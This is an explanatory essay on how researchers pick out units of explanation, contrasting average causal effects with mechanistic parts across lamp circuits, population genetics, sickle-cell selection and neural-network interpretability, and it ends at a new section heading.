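# Statistical and mechanistic units of explanation: what counts as a component of a model

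## Two ways to pick out a part of a system

A unit of explanation is a part of a system that researchers name when they account for what the system does. Geneticists name genes, and people who study the insides of artificial neural networks name neurons, features and circuits. Something is commonly treated as such a part on statistical grounds, because changing it makes a difference on average across many cases, or on mechanistic grounds, because it does a particular job at a particular place in the workings. The two grounds often pick out the same thing, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can pick out different things even in a very small system. *Component* is the neutral word for a candidate part before anyone has settled what makes it a part.

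### A lamp with two switches

Two switches, A and B, control a lamp. The lamp's score is 1 when it is lit and 0 when it is dark, and B is on in a fraction q of cases.

In one wiring, the lamp lights if A or B is on, and B is on in a fraction q of cases. Turning A on in every case gives the lamp an average value of 1, and turning it off in every case gives an average of q, so turning A on has an average effect of 1 − q. If the lamp is rewired to light only when A and B are both on, those averages become q and 0, and the average effect of A is q.

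| Share of cases with B on (q) | Average effect of A if the lamp needs A or B | Average effect of A if the lamp needs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The wiring stays the same within each column, but A's average effect goes from large to very small, or the reverse. As q varies, a single wiring can give any average effect between 0 and 1. In the middle row, two different wirings give the same average effect, so someone who knows only that A's average effect is 0.5 cannot work out how the lamp is wired.

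The same arithmetic applies in medicine. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) treat a disease as the result of several component causes acting together, so the strength of any one cause in a population depends on how common the other causes are. If the others become rarer, the measured strength can fall even though the biology hasn't changed. One of their examples is yellow shanks, a trait of certain fowl that requires both the right genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one strain and calls it genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain, feeds some of the birds white corn, and calls the trait dietary. The trait has the same AND wiring in both flocks, but each farmer sees only the effect of the cause that varies within the flock.

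The shares of an outcome attributed to such effects can also add up to more than 100%. In hypothetical cancer rates that Rothman and Greenland use, people who smoke and drink have 12 cases of head and neck cancer a year per 100,000, compared with 3 for people who only drink and 4 for people who only smoke. If those differences are causal, smoking accounts for 75% of the cases among people who do both (9 of 12), and alcohol accounts for 67% (8 of 12). Some cases count toward both percentages because they needed both causes.

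### Intervention, average effect and context

An *intervention* sets a component to a chosen value from outside, whatever value it would otherwise have taken. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x). Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines P(Y = y | do(X = x)) as the frequency of outcome y if someone enforced the condition X = x uniformly over the population, which is the quantity that a randomised experiment estimates. The corresponding mean is E[Y | do(x)], and for a component with two settings the *average effect* is

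E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)].

The "do" matters because setting a switch can give a different result from watching it. Suppose the owner of the lamp always flips both switches together. A visitor who only watches will find the lamp lit whenever A is on and dark whenever A is off, so the observed difference is 1 under either wiring. If the visitor sets A alone, the difference becomes 1 − q or q, depending on the wiring. The observed difference therefore partly reflects the owner's habits.

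*Context* means the state of everything else in the system when a component changes. For switch A the context is simply the position of B, and the average effect is a weighted sum over contexts:

(1 − q) × (effect of A with B off) + q × (effect of A with B on).

In the OR wiring the two effects are 1 and 0; in the AND wiring they are 0 and 1. An experimenter can therefore tell the wirings apart by trying A once with B off and once with B on, but not by running a million trials at q = 0.5 and keeping only the average.

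A *statistical unit* is a component picked out by its average effect on an outcome in a population. The classic example is the geneticist Ronald Fisher's average effect of a gene. Calling a component a statistical unit means claiming that changing it changes the outcome by a certain amount, on average, across that population. If the population changes, the claim needs checking again.

### Mechanism

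The usual starting point for the second kind of unit is *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of its examples is the synapse. A neuron releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next neuron, changing that neuron's voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. An account that leaves out one of these activities has a gap at that point, even if it correctly reports that stimulating the first neuron excites the second. In the paper, a function is the role that an entity or activity plays in a mechanism, such as a sodium channel's role in gating the flow of sodium when a nerve cell fires.

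Later philosophers loosened the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal version that many now accept: parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for the phenomenon. This version drops the requirement of regularity to include mechanisms that work only once. It keeps organisation, which distinguishes a mechanism from an aggregate, where the property of the whole is the sum of the properties of the parts. The lamp system would be an aggregate if each switch had its own lamp and we measured the total light. A would then add one lamp's worth of light whatever B was doing, so its average effect would not depend on q. Average effects measured in one population apply to others much more reliably when parts simply add than when they interact.

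A *mechanistic unit* is a component picked out by what it does and how it connects to other parts in a mechanism. For example, "A closes one of two parallel paths from the supply to the lamp" is a mechanistic claim. Anyone who has that claim and a value for q can calculate the average effect of A in a population that nobody has sampled, but they can't work out the wiring from the average effect. The mechanistic claim takes more evidence to establish, because it requires evidence about B and the wires as well as A, and it gives no effect size without q. A health ministry deciding what to do about smoking needs the effect size. Rothman and Greenland allow for this when they write that an effect can have great public health significance and little biological significance.

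Both kinds of unit rest on interventions, so the difference between them is not the difference between correlation and causation. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* sets out the philosopher James Woodward's view of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while every other variable stays fixed. Switch A passes that test under both wirings. It passes even in an AND lamp whose switch B is never on, where A's average effect is zero, because an experimenter could hold B on and then flip A. Biologists looking for mechanisms routinely intervene, by knocking out genes or switching on neurons with light. They then look for an arrangement of parts that fits the results from different contexts, whereas a study of average effects would pool those results.

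### What is inside a neural network

Neural networks are a good test of this because researchers can set any number inside one to any value and rerun it as often as they like. The search for mechanisms in trained networks is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

A network is a calculation arranged in *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list for the next. A position in the list is a *neuron*, and the number it holds on a given input is its *activation*. The *weights* are multipliers that set how strongly one activation feeds into another. Training adjusts the weights, which then normally stay fixed, while activations change with every input. A single artificial neuron can reproduce the behavior of either lamp. If it has two on-off inputs, each with a weight of 1, it computes OR when it switches on for sums above 0.5 and AND when the threshold is raised to 1.5.

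Nearly all recent language models use a design called the transformer, which cuts text into short pieces called tokens. Each layer contains *attention heads* that work in parallel. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give to other tokens and passes on a weighted sum of information from them. Heads are the parts that move information between places in a text. A second block in each layer then processes each token's list of numbers separately.

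To *ablate* a component is to remove its contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its mean over many inputs. Researchers run the model with and without the component and compare the outputs. The difference, averaged over a set of prompts, is an average effect in the sense above. The prompts are the population, and the rest of the network's activity on each prompt is the context. In a related method, activation patching, the replacement value comes from a run on another input. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, that zeros, added noise and values from other inputs identify different components.

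Which components to test is also an open question. A model has few enough layers to test one by one, but everything the model computes passes through each of them, so finding that a layer matters reveals little. Neurons are finer units, but they often respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues imagine one that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Groups of neurons quickly become too numerous to test one by one, because n neurons form 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, which passes a million at n = 20. Researchers can also test a *direction*, a fixed weighted mixture of activations such as 0.8 times one neuron's plus 0.6 times another's. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers need a further method for choosing which to examine. According to Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, any structure that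 serves a function in the system can qualify as a part, even if engineers did not specify it or it is spread across many neurons.

Three more terms can be loosely defined. A *feature* is a candidate unit of what a network represents, often a direction in its activations. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out some behaviour. A *module* is a group of components that belong together, either statistically, because their effects vary together, or mechanistically, because they connect more tightly with one another than with the rest of the network.

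### The trouble with "feature"

"Feature" is the least settled of the three. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what interpretability findings can support, list four different objects that go by the name:

- a single neuron;
- a linear direction in activation space;
- an element of a dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a long list;
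- a node in a circuit.

Their own definition is different again: a feature is any subspace (a line or a plane, say) of the space in which they describe a layer's activity, and whether it means anything to a human is a separate question for experiment. The four definitions refer to different things. For example, a neuron is part of the original model, while a dictionary element comes from a second round of training and may depend on the experimenter's choices there. Joshi and colleagues add that "mechanism" and "circuit" are used just as loosely, so two papers can use the same word for different quantities, measured with different interventions, which makes their results hard to compare.

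Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use "feature" for something inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture or positive sentiment in a review. Philosophers call the internal item the *vehicle* of a representation and the thing it stands for the *content*. "The model has a curve feature" could refer to either. Evidence about which contents a model represents may not show which vehicles carry them.

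Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true set of parts, and they recommend judging a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. Biologists similarly describe the same animal as organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain. This approach is sensible, but not all divisions are equally good for a given purpose, and a researcher who claims to have found the part that performs some operation can still be wrong about the operation.

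### Showing that a part matters and showing what it does

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates *causal relevance* from *causal role*. A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is what it contributes to the computation. Ablation and patching can establish relevance, but the same measured effect may fit several accounts of the role, just as an effect of 0.5 fits both lamps.

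The distinction matters in practice when studying refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, Joshi and colleagues would let a researcher conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold up against new ways of tricking the model.

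Disabling a part can give a misleading measure of what it contributes, because the rest of the system reacts. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one song area stopped the singing at once, while permanently destroying the area caused only a temporary deficit. On their reading, the sudden silencing had disrupted circuits further downstream, so its effect was a poor measure of what the area itself contributes. In language models, ablation can instead understate a part's contribution. After researchers ablate an attention head, later components can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input, so the average effect may be small even when the head was making a real contribution.

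Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs and deriving predictions about where and when an effect should appear, which downstream quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. Even the lamp can require such predictions. Suppose that it lights only when both switches are on. A and B might sit one after the other on a single wire, or each might have its own line to a small controller that lights the lamp when both lines are live. The lamp behaves the same way in both designs for all four switch settings, so no measurement at the lamp can distinguish them. A meter on the wire at B can, because with A off and B on, it reads nothing in the first design and shows a signal in the second.

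## The gene as an average effect and as a stretch of DNA

For decades geneticists could not measure genes directly. They crossed plants or animals, counted the offspring, and inferred genes from the differences they saw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* describes a cross by collaborators of Thomas Hunt Morgan, who founded fruit-fly genetics. They mated red-eyed females with purple-eyed males, and all the offspring had red eyes. To explain this, they assumed that each fly carries two copies of an eye-colour gene, one from each parent, and that the gene comes in two versions, or *alleles*. The mothers had two normal copies and the fathers had two purple ones. Each offspring therefore got one of each, and a single normal copy is enough to make the eyes red.

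A fly's *genotype* is the pair of alleles it carries, and its *phenotype* is the trait an observer sees. A *homozygote* has two copies of the same allele, and a *heterozygote* has two different alleles.

This explanation doesn't depend on what a gene consists of or how it colours an eye. Wilhelm Johannsen, who coined the word "gene" in 1909, deliberately left such questions open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, he meant only that "something" in the reproductive cells helps to determine a property of the organism. Geneticists could identify a gene only through differences between genotypes that led to differences between phenotypes.

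### Fisher's average excess and average effect

Height and milk yield vary by degrees, and many genes influence them, so a geneticist who studies such traits wants to know how much one gene adds. Fisher defined two quantities that seem to measure this. *The causal meaning of Fisher's average effect* (Lee and Chow, 2013) uses an example to show how they differ. A gene has alleles A₁ and A₂, and a population of 100 contains 40 A₁A₁ individuals, 40 A₁A₂ and 20 A₂A₂. Changing an A₁A₁ individual to A₁A₂ adds 3 units to some trait, and changing an A₁A₂ individual to A₂A₂ subtracts 2, so if A₁A₁ scores 0, A₁A₂ scores 3 and A₂A₂ scores 1.

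To find the *average excess*, an observer sorts the population into two groups. One contains all the A₂A₂ individuals and half the heterozygotes, and the other contains all the A₁A₁ individuals and the remaining heterozygotes. The group means are 2 and 1, so the average excess of A₂ over A₁ is 1.

In 1941, Fisher described the *average effect* as the increase in the population's total measurement, per gene changed, when an experimenter turns some A₁ genes into A₂, "as it might be by mutation". He also gave a formula for it, the slope of the best-fitting straight line when the trait is plotted against the number of A₂ copies (0, 1 or 2). In the example, the slope is 6/7, or about 0.86.

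The average excess is larger because alleles of the same kind occur together in this population more often than chance would have it. Carriers of one A₂ therefore tend to carry another. Falconer (1985), in *A note on Fisher's 'average effect' and 'average excess'*, gives the relation as

average excess = average effect × (1 + F),

where F, the inbreeding coefficient, is 0 under random mating and 1 in a completely inbred population. Here F is 1/6, and 6/7 × 7/6 = 1. Fisher needed both quantities for his theorem of natural selection, because selection changes the frequency of an allele in proportion to its average excess, while the population's mean then changes in proportion to the average effect.

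### Falconer's puzzle

Falconer took Fisher's description of the experiment literally: choose A₁ genes at random, turn each into A₂, and average the results. In the example, the A₁A₁ individuals hold 80 of the 120 A₁ genes and the heterozygotes hold 40. Two-thirds of the changes therefore add 3 and one-third subtract 2, so the average change is 4/3, whereas the slope was 6/7. Turning random A₂ genes into A₁ changes the trait by −1/2 on average, which is the reverse of neither 4/3 nor the slope. Falconer showed algebraically that the experiment and the slope agree only if mating is random or if heterozygotes lie exactly midway between the two homozygotes. He found this surprising, since Fisher seemed to regard the imagined replacement as the basis of the concept.

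Lee and Chow's answer depends on Fisher's condition that the experiment take place "without change in the environment, or the mating system". They take this to mean that the experimenter must preserve how alleles pair up. If P, 2Q and R are the frequencies of A₁A₁, A₁A₂ and A₂A₂, the ratio λ = Q²/(PR) measures this pairing and equals 1 under random mating.

Suppose that the experimenter makes a small number n₁ of changes from A₁A₁ to A₁A₂, and n₂ from A₁A₂ to A₂A₂, both as shares of the population. P falls by n₁, R rises by n₂, and 2Q changes by n₁ − n₂. For λ to stay constant, the proportional changes in P and R must add up to twice the proportional change in Q:

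−n₁/P + n₂/R = (n₁ − n₂)/Q.

Rearranging this gives n₁/n₂ = P(Q + R) / R(P + Q). The two kinds of change must therefore occur in the ratio c₁ to c₂, where c₁ = P(Q + R) and c₂ = R(P + Q), and the average effect is

α = [c₁ × (effect of A₁A₁ → A₁A₂) + c₂ × (effect of A₁A₂ → A₂A₂)] / (c₁ + c₂).

In the example, P is 0.4 and Q and R are both 0.2, so c₁ is 0.16 and c₂ is 0.12, a ratio of 4 to 3. The average effect is (4 × 3 − 3 × 2)/7 = 6/7, which equals the slope exactly. Lee and Chow also work through the substitutions one at a time. After four changes from A₁A₁ to A₁A₂ and three from A₁A₂ to A₂A₂, the genotype numbers are 36, 41 and 23. The total has risen by 6 units over 7 substitutions, and λ has changed only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.508.

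Lee and Chow derive λ by requiring the two definitions to agree, so a sceptic could object that the agreement is built in. But Fisher had stated the same condition in 1941, in an argument so compressed that it puzzled later readers. Price (1972) blamed the long controversy over Fisher's theorem on "incomprehensibility rather than error". A more serious limitation is that the result covers only one gene with two alleles. For several genes, Lee and Chow could not find a condition that depends on genotype frequencies alone. The experimenter also needs to know how far each genotype's trait value departs from a simple sum of its alleles' effects.

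### One gene with many average effects

Under random mating the weights become very simple. If A₂ has frequency p, the other copy in an individual is A₂ with probability p and A₁ with probability 1 − p. Turning an A₁ into an A₂ therefore adds 3 with probability 1 − p and subtracts 2 with probability p, so

α = 3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p.

| Frequency of A₂ (p) | A₁A₁ | A₁A₂ | A₂A₂ | Average effect of A₁ → A₂ |
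|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 2 |
| 0.4 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 16% | 48% | 36% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4% | 32% | 64% | −1 |

The gene works the same way in every row. A substitution still adds 3 or subtracts 2, depending on the other copy, which plays the same role as switch B in the lamp example. But a breeder who wants a higher score should favour A₂ in the population at the top of the table and A₁ in the one at the bottom. The row for 0.6 is the easiest to misread as showing that the gene does nothing, because the average effect is zero even though a substitution would change the trait by 2 or 3 units in every individual.

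The average effect also depends on mating patterns. In Lee and Chow's population, with genotype counts of 40, 40 and 20, A₂ has frequency 0.4, as in the second row, but the average effect is 6/7 instead of 1 because mating isn't random.

None of this makes the average effect less useful for prediction. When allele frequencies shift slightly, the population mean changes by twice the average effect times the change in frequency, because each individual has two copies of the gene. If the frequency of A₂ rises from 0.80 to 0.81, the mean falls by about 0.02, and the breeder can calculate this without knowing the chemistry.

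### When genotypes and environments go together

So far we have assumed that the environment does not vary with genotype. If some genotypes tend to live in better conditions, the slope no longer matches the result of the experiment, even with the right weights. Lee and Chow illustrate this with a well-known apocryphal case, the "chopstick gene". A geneticist measures skill with chopsticks in a sample of Europeans and East Asians. Eating with chopsticks is more common in one group than in the other, and many alleles also differ in frequency between the groups, so the slope of skill on the number of copies will be nonzero for many genes. But changing one of those genes in a fertilised egg would not affect the resulting person's skill with chopsticks.

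Natural selection can produce the same problem without geography. Lee and Chow simulated 20,000 organisms whose probability of surviving to reproduce was 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 depending on genotype, plus or minus 0.3 depending on whether their environment was, by chance, good or bad. Each A₂ gene added 0.1, so the experimental average effect was 0.1 throughout. The slope was also 0.100 at fertilisation, but it had fallen to 0.060 among the organisms still alive after ten rounds of selection. Organisms with a poor genotype had mostly survived because they were in a good environment, so genotype and environment were negatively correlated among the survivors, and the slope mixed their effects.

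Lee and Chow conclude that the experimental definition should take priority, although modern textbooks give only the regression. The experimental definition concerns the effect of changing an allele rather than observing which alleles individuals carry, and the argument for it seems right if the average effect is to describe what genes cause. Their definition still depends on the environment, because it averages a substitution's effect over environments in the proportions in which they occur. If the substitution matters more in some environments than in others, a change in diet or climate can alter its average effect while every allele frequency stays the same.

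Something close to this experiment occurs naturally. Each parent passes on one of its two copies of a gene at random, so comparisons within families are close to a randomised trial. Fisher remarked that the genotypes from a single mating "have been beautifully randomized" by the process that forms reproductive cells.

### The gene as a difference maker

Even a perfectly measured average effect describes only the difference between two alleles, and a gene that accounts for a difference in a trait may be a small part of what produces the trait. Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant made this point about eye colour in fruit flies. A difference in one gene separates red eyes from white, but making the red colour takes at least five genes and probably many more, so he refused to identify any single gene with red eyes.

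The philosopher C. Kenneth Waters turned this into a principle about classical genetics: a difference in a gene causes a uniform difference in a trait, given a particular genetic and environmental context. *Causes that Make a Difference* (Waters 2007) calls such a cause an *actual difference maker*. Many things could change a fly's eye colour, but only one of them, a gene, actually varied in Morgan's experimental stocks. What counts as the actual difference maker always depends on the population. In the two flocks of fowl with yellow shanks, it would be the genes in one and the diet in the other.

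That doesn't explain why biologists single out genes so often. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), contemporary philosophers usually resist the idea that scientists choose which causes to emphasise arbitrarily. These philosophers look for features that make a cause worth citing, such as *specificity*. Roughly, a cause is specific if many different changes to it produce many correspondingly different effects. For example, a radio's tuning dial is a much more specific cause of what the radio plays than its mains switch is. DNA is highly specific in this sense because changes at different points in its sequence can change different points in the molecules that a cell makes from it. This reason for singling out genes has little to do with which alleles vary in a population.

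### The gene as a sequence for a product

A cell uses a stretch of DNA as a template for a molecule of RNA, and uses many of these RNAs as templates for proteins. In 1994 Waters proposed that in molecular biology a gene is always a gene *for* a linear sequence in some product, at whatever stage of this process the speaker has in mind. This definition accounts for introns, the pieces that cells cut out of an RNA before using it. An intron belongs to the gene for the initial RNA but not to the gene for the protein.

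Griffiths and Neumann-Held (1999), in *The many faces of the gene*, object that this multiplies genes without making anything clearer, since biologists already have exact words for introns, coding regions and the rest. They also note that cells can cut and join the same RNA in several ways, and can even add or delete individual letters, so the DNA sequence alone doesn't determine the product. They propose to call the whole process that yields a particular protein a gene, including the parts of the process that lie outside the DNA. Their proposal fits the definition of a mechanism well, but a gene of this kind has no single location on a chromosome. They accept this because they think no fixed stretch of DNA could play the developmental role that biologists expect of genes.

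They separate this from the *evolutionary gene*, which the biologist George Williams introduced in 1966 as any stretch of DNA, coding or not, that competes with alternatives for a place in future generations. Griffiths and Neumann-Held instead treat the evolutionary gene as a heritable potential for a trait, which need not correspond to any particular stretch of DNA. One of their reasons is a model of butterfly wing patterns by H. Frederick Nijhout and Susan Paulsen, in which six genes each control one developmental parameter. Whether a gene looked major, minor or neutral depended entirely on the other genes present, and could change quickly as selection went on. The sign change in the table above shows the same dependence for a single gene.

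### Where the two genes lie in different places

Orgogozo, Peluffo and Morizot (2016), in *The “Mendelian Gene” and the “Molecular Gene”*, divide current uses of the word "gene" into two. A *Mendelian gene* is a unit that parents pass to offspring and that biologists detect through a difference in phenotype. A *molecular gene* is a stretch of DNA that cells transcribe into RNA and that codes for an RNA or protein with a known or presumed function. In the terms of the previous section, the Mendelian gene is close to a statistical unit and the molecular gene to a mechanistic one.

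A gene defined by its average effect often coincides with a stretch of DNA. Morgan reported white-eyed flies in 1910, and in 1981 molecular biologists isolated the DNA responsible. They then inserted a normal copy into white-eyed flies, at many places on the chromosomes, and this restored the eye colour. By trying smaller pieces, they narrowed the necessary stretch to 9,900 bases (the letters of DNA), including about 2,000 on either side of the coding region. Breeders had known the gene only as a difference in eye colour, and these experiments identified its location and product.

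But four mutants at the same place on the chromosome, called *white-spotted*, have speckled yellow-brown eyes, and their DNA differs from normal between 900 and 1,300 bases before the transcribed region begins. Tracking the speckles through a breeding experiment therefore leads to this regulatory DNA, which influences how cells use the gene, rather than to the sequence that specifies the protein. Many biologists count regulatory DNA as part of the gene, which lets both methods identify the same gene. This is harder to do when the regulatory region lies far from the rest of the gene or regulates more than one gene, and Griffiths and Neumann-Held note that both can happen in animals and plants.

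Orgogozo and colleagues collect further mismatches, some of them much larger.

| Difference in phenotype | DNA that differs | Molecular genes affected |
|---|---|---|
| Speckled eyes in fruit flies | Part of a 400-base region before the transcribed DNA | *white*, through its regulation |
| Curly wings in fruit flies | One base | *duox* |
| Rose comb in chickens | An inverted stretch of 7.4 million bases | At least two |
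| Williams–Beuren syndrome in humans | A deletion of 1.5–1.8 million bases | Several |
| Slow cell division in yeast | 31 base pairs in a centromere, a structural part of a chromosome | None |

Flies with one copy of the *Curly* allele have wings that bend upwards, and flies with two copies die. Biologists traced the allele to a single changed base in the gene *duox*. Mutations that disable *duox* also kill flies with two copies, but they don't curl any fly's wings. When experimenters made normal flies produce large amounts of a Duox protein altered at the same position, the wings curled, but extra normal protein didn't curl them. Disabling the molecular gene therefore shows that flies need it to live, but doesn't explain why the *Curly* allele bends their wings.

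### Which gene a biologist needs

Biologists mix up the two concepts in ordinary conversation and in print. Orgogozo and colleagues quote a question from an online science forum about why people share only 50% of their genes with their own daughters if they share 98% with a chimpanzee and 60% with a banana. The chimpanzee and banana figures refer to molecular genes, while the daughter figure refers to Mendelian ones. Sturtevant and his colleague George Beadle wrote a genetics textbook together before they noticed that they used the word "gene" differently. By the *white* gene, Sturtevant meant a specific mutant version, while Beadle meant all versions, including the normal one.

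Recent research papers also switch between the Mendelian and molecular senses of "gene." Orgogozo and colleagues cite one in *Science* whose "genes" encode smell receptors and one in *PLoS Genetics* in which combinations of "genes" keep species from interbreeding. A single paper that looks for associations between DNA and traits often analyzes Mendelian genes but discusses its results in terms of molecular ones.

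In 1985 the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg argued that molecular biology could not make the Mendelian gene obsolete, because the pathways from DNA to red eye pigment branch and overlap too much for a usable molecular definition of the gene for red eyes. Waters replied that classical geneticists such as Sturtevant already knew about this complexity and had explained only differences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, biologists now routinely find those differences in DNA. Waters's argument is stronger, since the *white* and *Curly* alleles are both differences of this kind. Still, finding the altered base isn't enough to determine the average effect, which also depends on allele frequencies, mating patterns and environments.

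According to Orgogozo and colleagues, the Mendelian gene explains why individuals that can interbreed differ from one another, while the molecular gene explains how an individual develops a trait. Population geneticists need the Mendelian concept to follow alleles as they spread, and breeders need average effects to predict the next generation. Cell and developmental biologists need the molecular concept to follow the steps from DNA to RNA to protein to tissue.

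Explaining the beaks of Darwin's finches requires both senses of "gene". Species with different beak shapes also differ in how strongly the gene *BMP4* is active while the beak develops, so *BMP4* is a molecular gene involved in beak shape. When Orgogozo and colleagues wrote, nobody had found the mutation responsible for the difference. It could lie in another gene that acts earlier and controls *BMP4*. If so, a biologist who tracked beak shape through crosses would identify that gene instead of *BMP4*.

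## Sickle-cell disease and whether an average can be a cause

George Williams introduced the evolutionary gene in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). In the same book, he started a long argument by claiming that substituting one gene for another must have "an arithmetic mean effect on fitness" in any population, however much the gene's effects depend on other genes and on the environment. An organism's *fitness* is its expected success at surviving and reproducing. Williams concluded that biologists can score each allele of a gene against the others, repeat this for every gene, and attribute adaptation to selection acting on each gene independently.

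*Genic selectionism* is the view that natural selection is best understood as acting on single genes. Critics objected that an allele can have an average effect on fitness, just as it can have Fisher's average effect on height, without that average being what makes the allele spread. Nobody disputes that the average exists, since any set of numbers has a mean.

### The rowing coach

Richard Dawkins made genic selectionism famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), partly through an analogy in which rowers stand for genes and boats for bodies. A coach wants to put together the best crew but can only watch whole boats race. Every day he shuffles the candidates into new crews at random and races them. A good rower sometimes loses because of weak crewmates, but after a few weeks the same people keep turning up in the winning boats, and the coach chooses them.

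Dawkins also considered rowers who depend on one another. Suppose some speak only English and others only German, and crews do better when their members can talk to each other. If most candidates speak English, a German speaker will usually be put in a mixed boat and lose. The coach will end up with a crew of only English speakers, even if the German speakers row just as well. Dawkins maintained that the coach is still choosing individuals by their records, although he may appear to be choosing language groups.

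Those records can hide the effect of a rower's language. Suppose a crew has only two rowers, and their boat passes a time trial only if both speak the same language. When 70% of the candidates speak English and the rest speak German, English speakers pass 70% of their trials and German speakers pass 30%. When the candidates are evenly split, both groups pass half their trials, so the coach has no reason to prefer either, even though every result depends on whether the two rowers share a language.

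### Three genotypes and two alleles

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the geneticist Richard Lewontin found the same problem in a real gene. Their paper *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982) centres on sickle-cell disease, which results from an allele, S, of a haemoglobin gene. People with two copies of S have the disease, and without treatment they often die before adulthood. People with two copies of the normal allele, A, are more likely to die of malaria. People with one copy of each (heterozygotes) have substantial protection against malaria and usually avoid the disease. Where malaria is common, they are therefore fitter than people with two copies of the same allele (homozygotes). Geneticists call this *heterozygote superiority*.

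Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the fitnesses of AA, AS and SS, and let p and q be the frequencies of A and S. Under random mating, the three genotypes start life in the proportions p², 2pq and q². All the gene copies in AA individuals are A, and so are half of those in heterozygotes, so the share of A copies that gets through selection is proportional to p²w₁ + pqw₂. Dividing by p, the share of A copies at the start, gives the fitness of the allele:

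W_A = w₁p + w₂q.

Similarly, W_S = w₂p + w₃q. Each allele's fitness is an average over its possible partners, weighted by how common they are.

Suppose that w₁ is 0.9, w₂ is 1 and w₃ is 0.2. These are invented values, but they have the right order.

| Frequency of S (q) | W_A | W_S | What happens to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.992 | It spreads |
| 0.11 | 0.911 | 0.911 | It stays at the same frequency |
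| 0.30 | 0.930 | 0.760 | It declines |

When the S allele is rare, nearly every copy is paired with an A, so its average fitness is high. As S spreads, a larger share of its copies end up in people with the disease, and its average fitness falls. The population settles where the average fitnesses of the two alleles are equal, which with these values is at q = 1/9.

Sober and Lewontin considered the extreme case in which both homozygotes always die. Then w₁ and w₃ are 0 and w₂ is 1, so W_A equals q and W_S equals p. All the survivors are heterozygotes, so after one generation each allele has a frequency of exactly 0.5, whatever it was before. From then on, a quarter of each new generation is AA, half is AS and a quarter is SS, because only the heterozygotes survive to mate. Both alleles have a fitness of 0.5, so a biologist who looks only at single genes will find no difference in fitness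 and conclude that there is no selection, even though half of each generation dies solely because of their genotype.

### What the averages leave out

Sober and Lewontin called allele fitnesses artefacts. They accepted that biologists can use these fitnesses to predict allele frequencies, but objected that the fitnesses misrepresent what causes the frequencies to change. One reason is that both averages in the table above change from row to row, although malaria, haemoglobin and the three genotype fitnesses stay the same.

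The calculation of allele fitnesses from genotype fitnesses and allele frequencies also can't be reversed. Take a population with p = 0.5 in which every genotype has a fitness of 0.5, so that half of each generation dies regardless of its genes. W_A and W_S are both 0.5, the same values as when both homozygotes die and all heterozygotes survive. The allele fitnesses are therefore the same under the strongest possible selection against homozygotes as under no selection. This is the two-switch problem again, with each allele as part of the other's context.

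The difficulty extends beyond a single gene. Sober and Lewontin also used fitness estimates for the Australian grasshopper *Moraba scurra*, in which two different chromosomes each come in two forms. A grasshopper has two copies of each chromosome, so there are nine possible combinations.

| Second chromosome | First chromosome: two copies of form 1 | First chromosome: one of each | First chromosome: two copies of form 2 |
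|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of form 1 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.834 |
| One of each | 0.670 | 1.006 | 0.901 |
| Two copies of form 2 | 0.657 | 0.657 | 1.067 |

In the first two rows, grasshoppers with one of each form of the first chromosome do best. In the last row they do much worse than those with two copies of form 2. A geneticist who ignores the second chromosome has to average down each column, and the averages depend on how common each row is. If the chromosomes pair at random, the average for the middle column is about 0.09 higher than for the right-hand one when 30% of the second chromosomes have form 2, but about 0.14 lower when 70% do.

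The fitness of a genotype at one locus can be as much of an average as the fitness of an allele. This strengthens Sober and Lewontin's argument against single genes but raises a problem for their alternative. Each of the nine fitness values is also an average over the grasshopper's other chromosomes and the weather, and nobody has shown that adding more detail would eventually produce a fitness that isn't an average.

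They did not think that dependence on context was enough to prove that selection acts on something larger than a gene. Their example was a gene whose effect can be blocked by a suppressor gene elsewhere in the genome. Selection may still act on the first gene, even though its effect depends on whether the suppressor is present. The suppressor only removes that effect, whereas the effect of S can reverse, depending on its partner. With the values used earlier, replacing an A with an S adds 0.1 to fitness if the partner is A and subtracts 0.8 if the partner is S.

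### Other alleles as part of the environment

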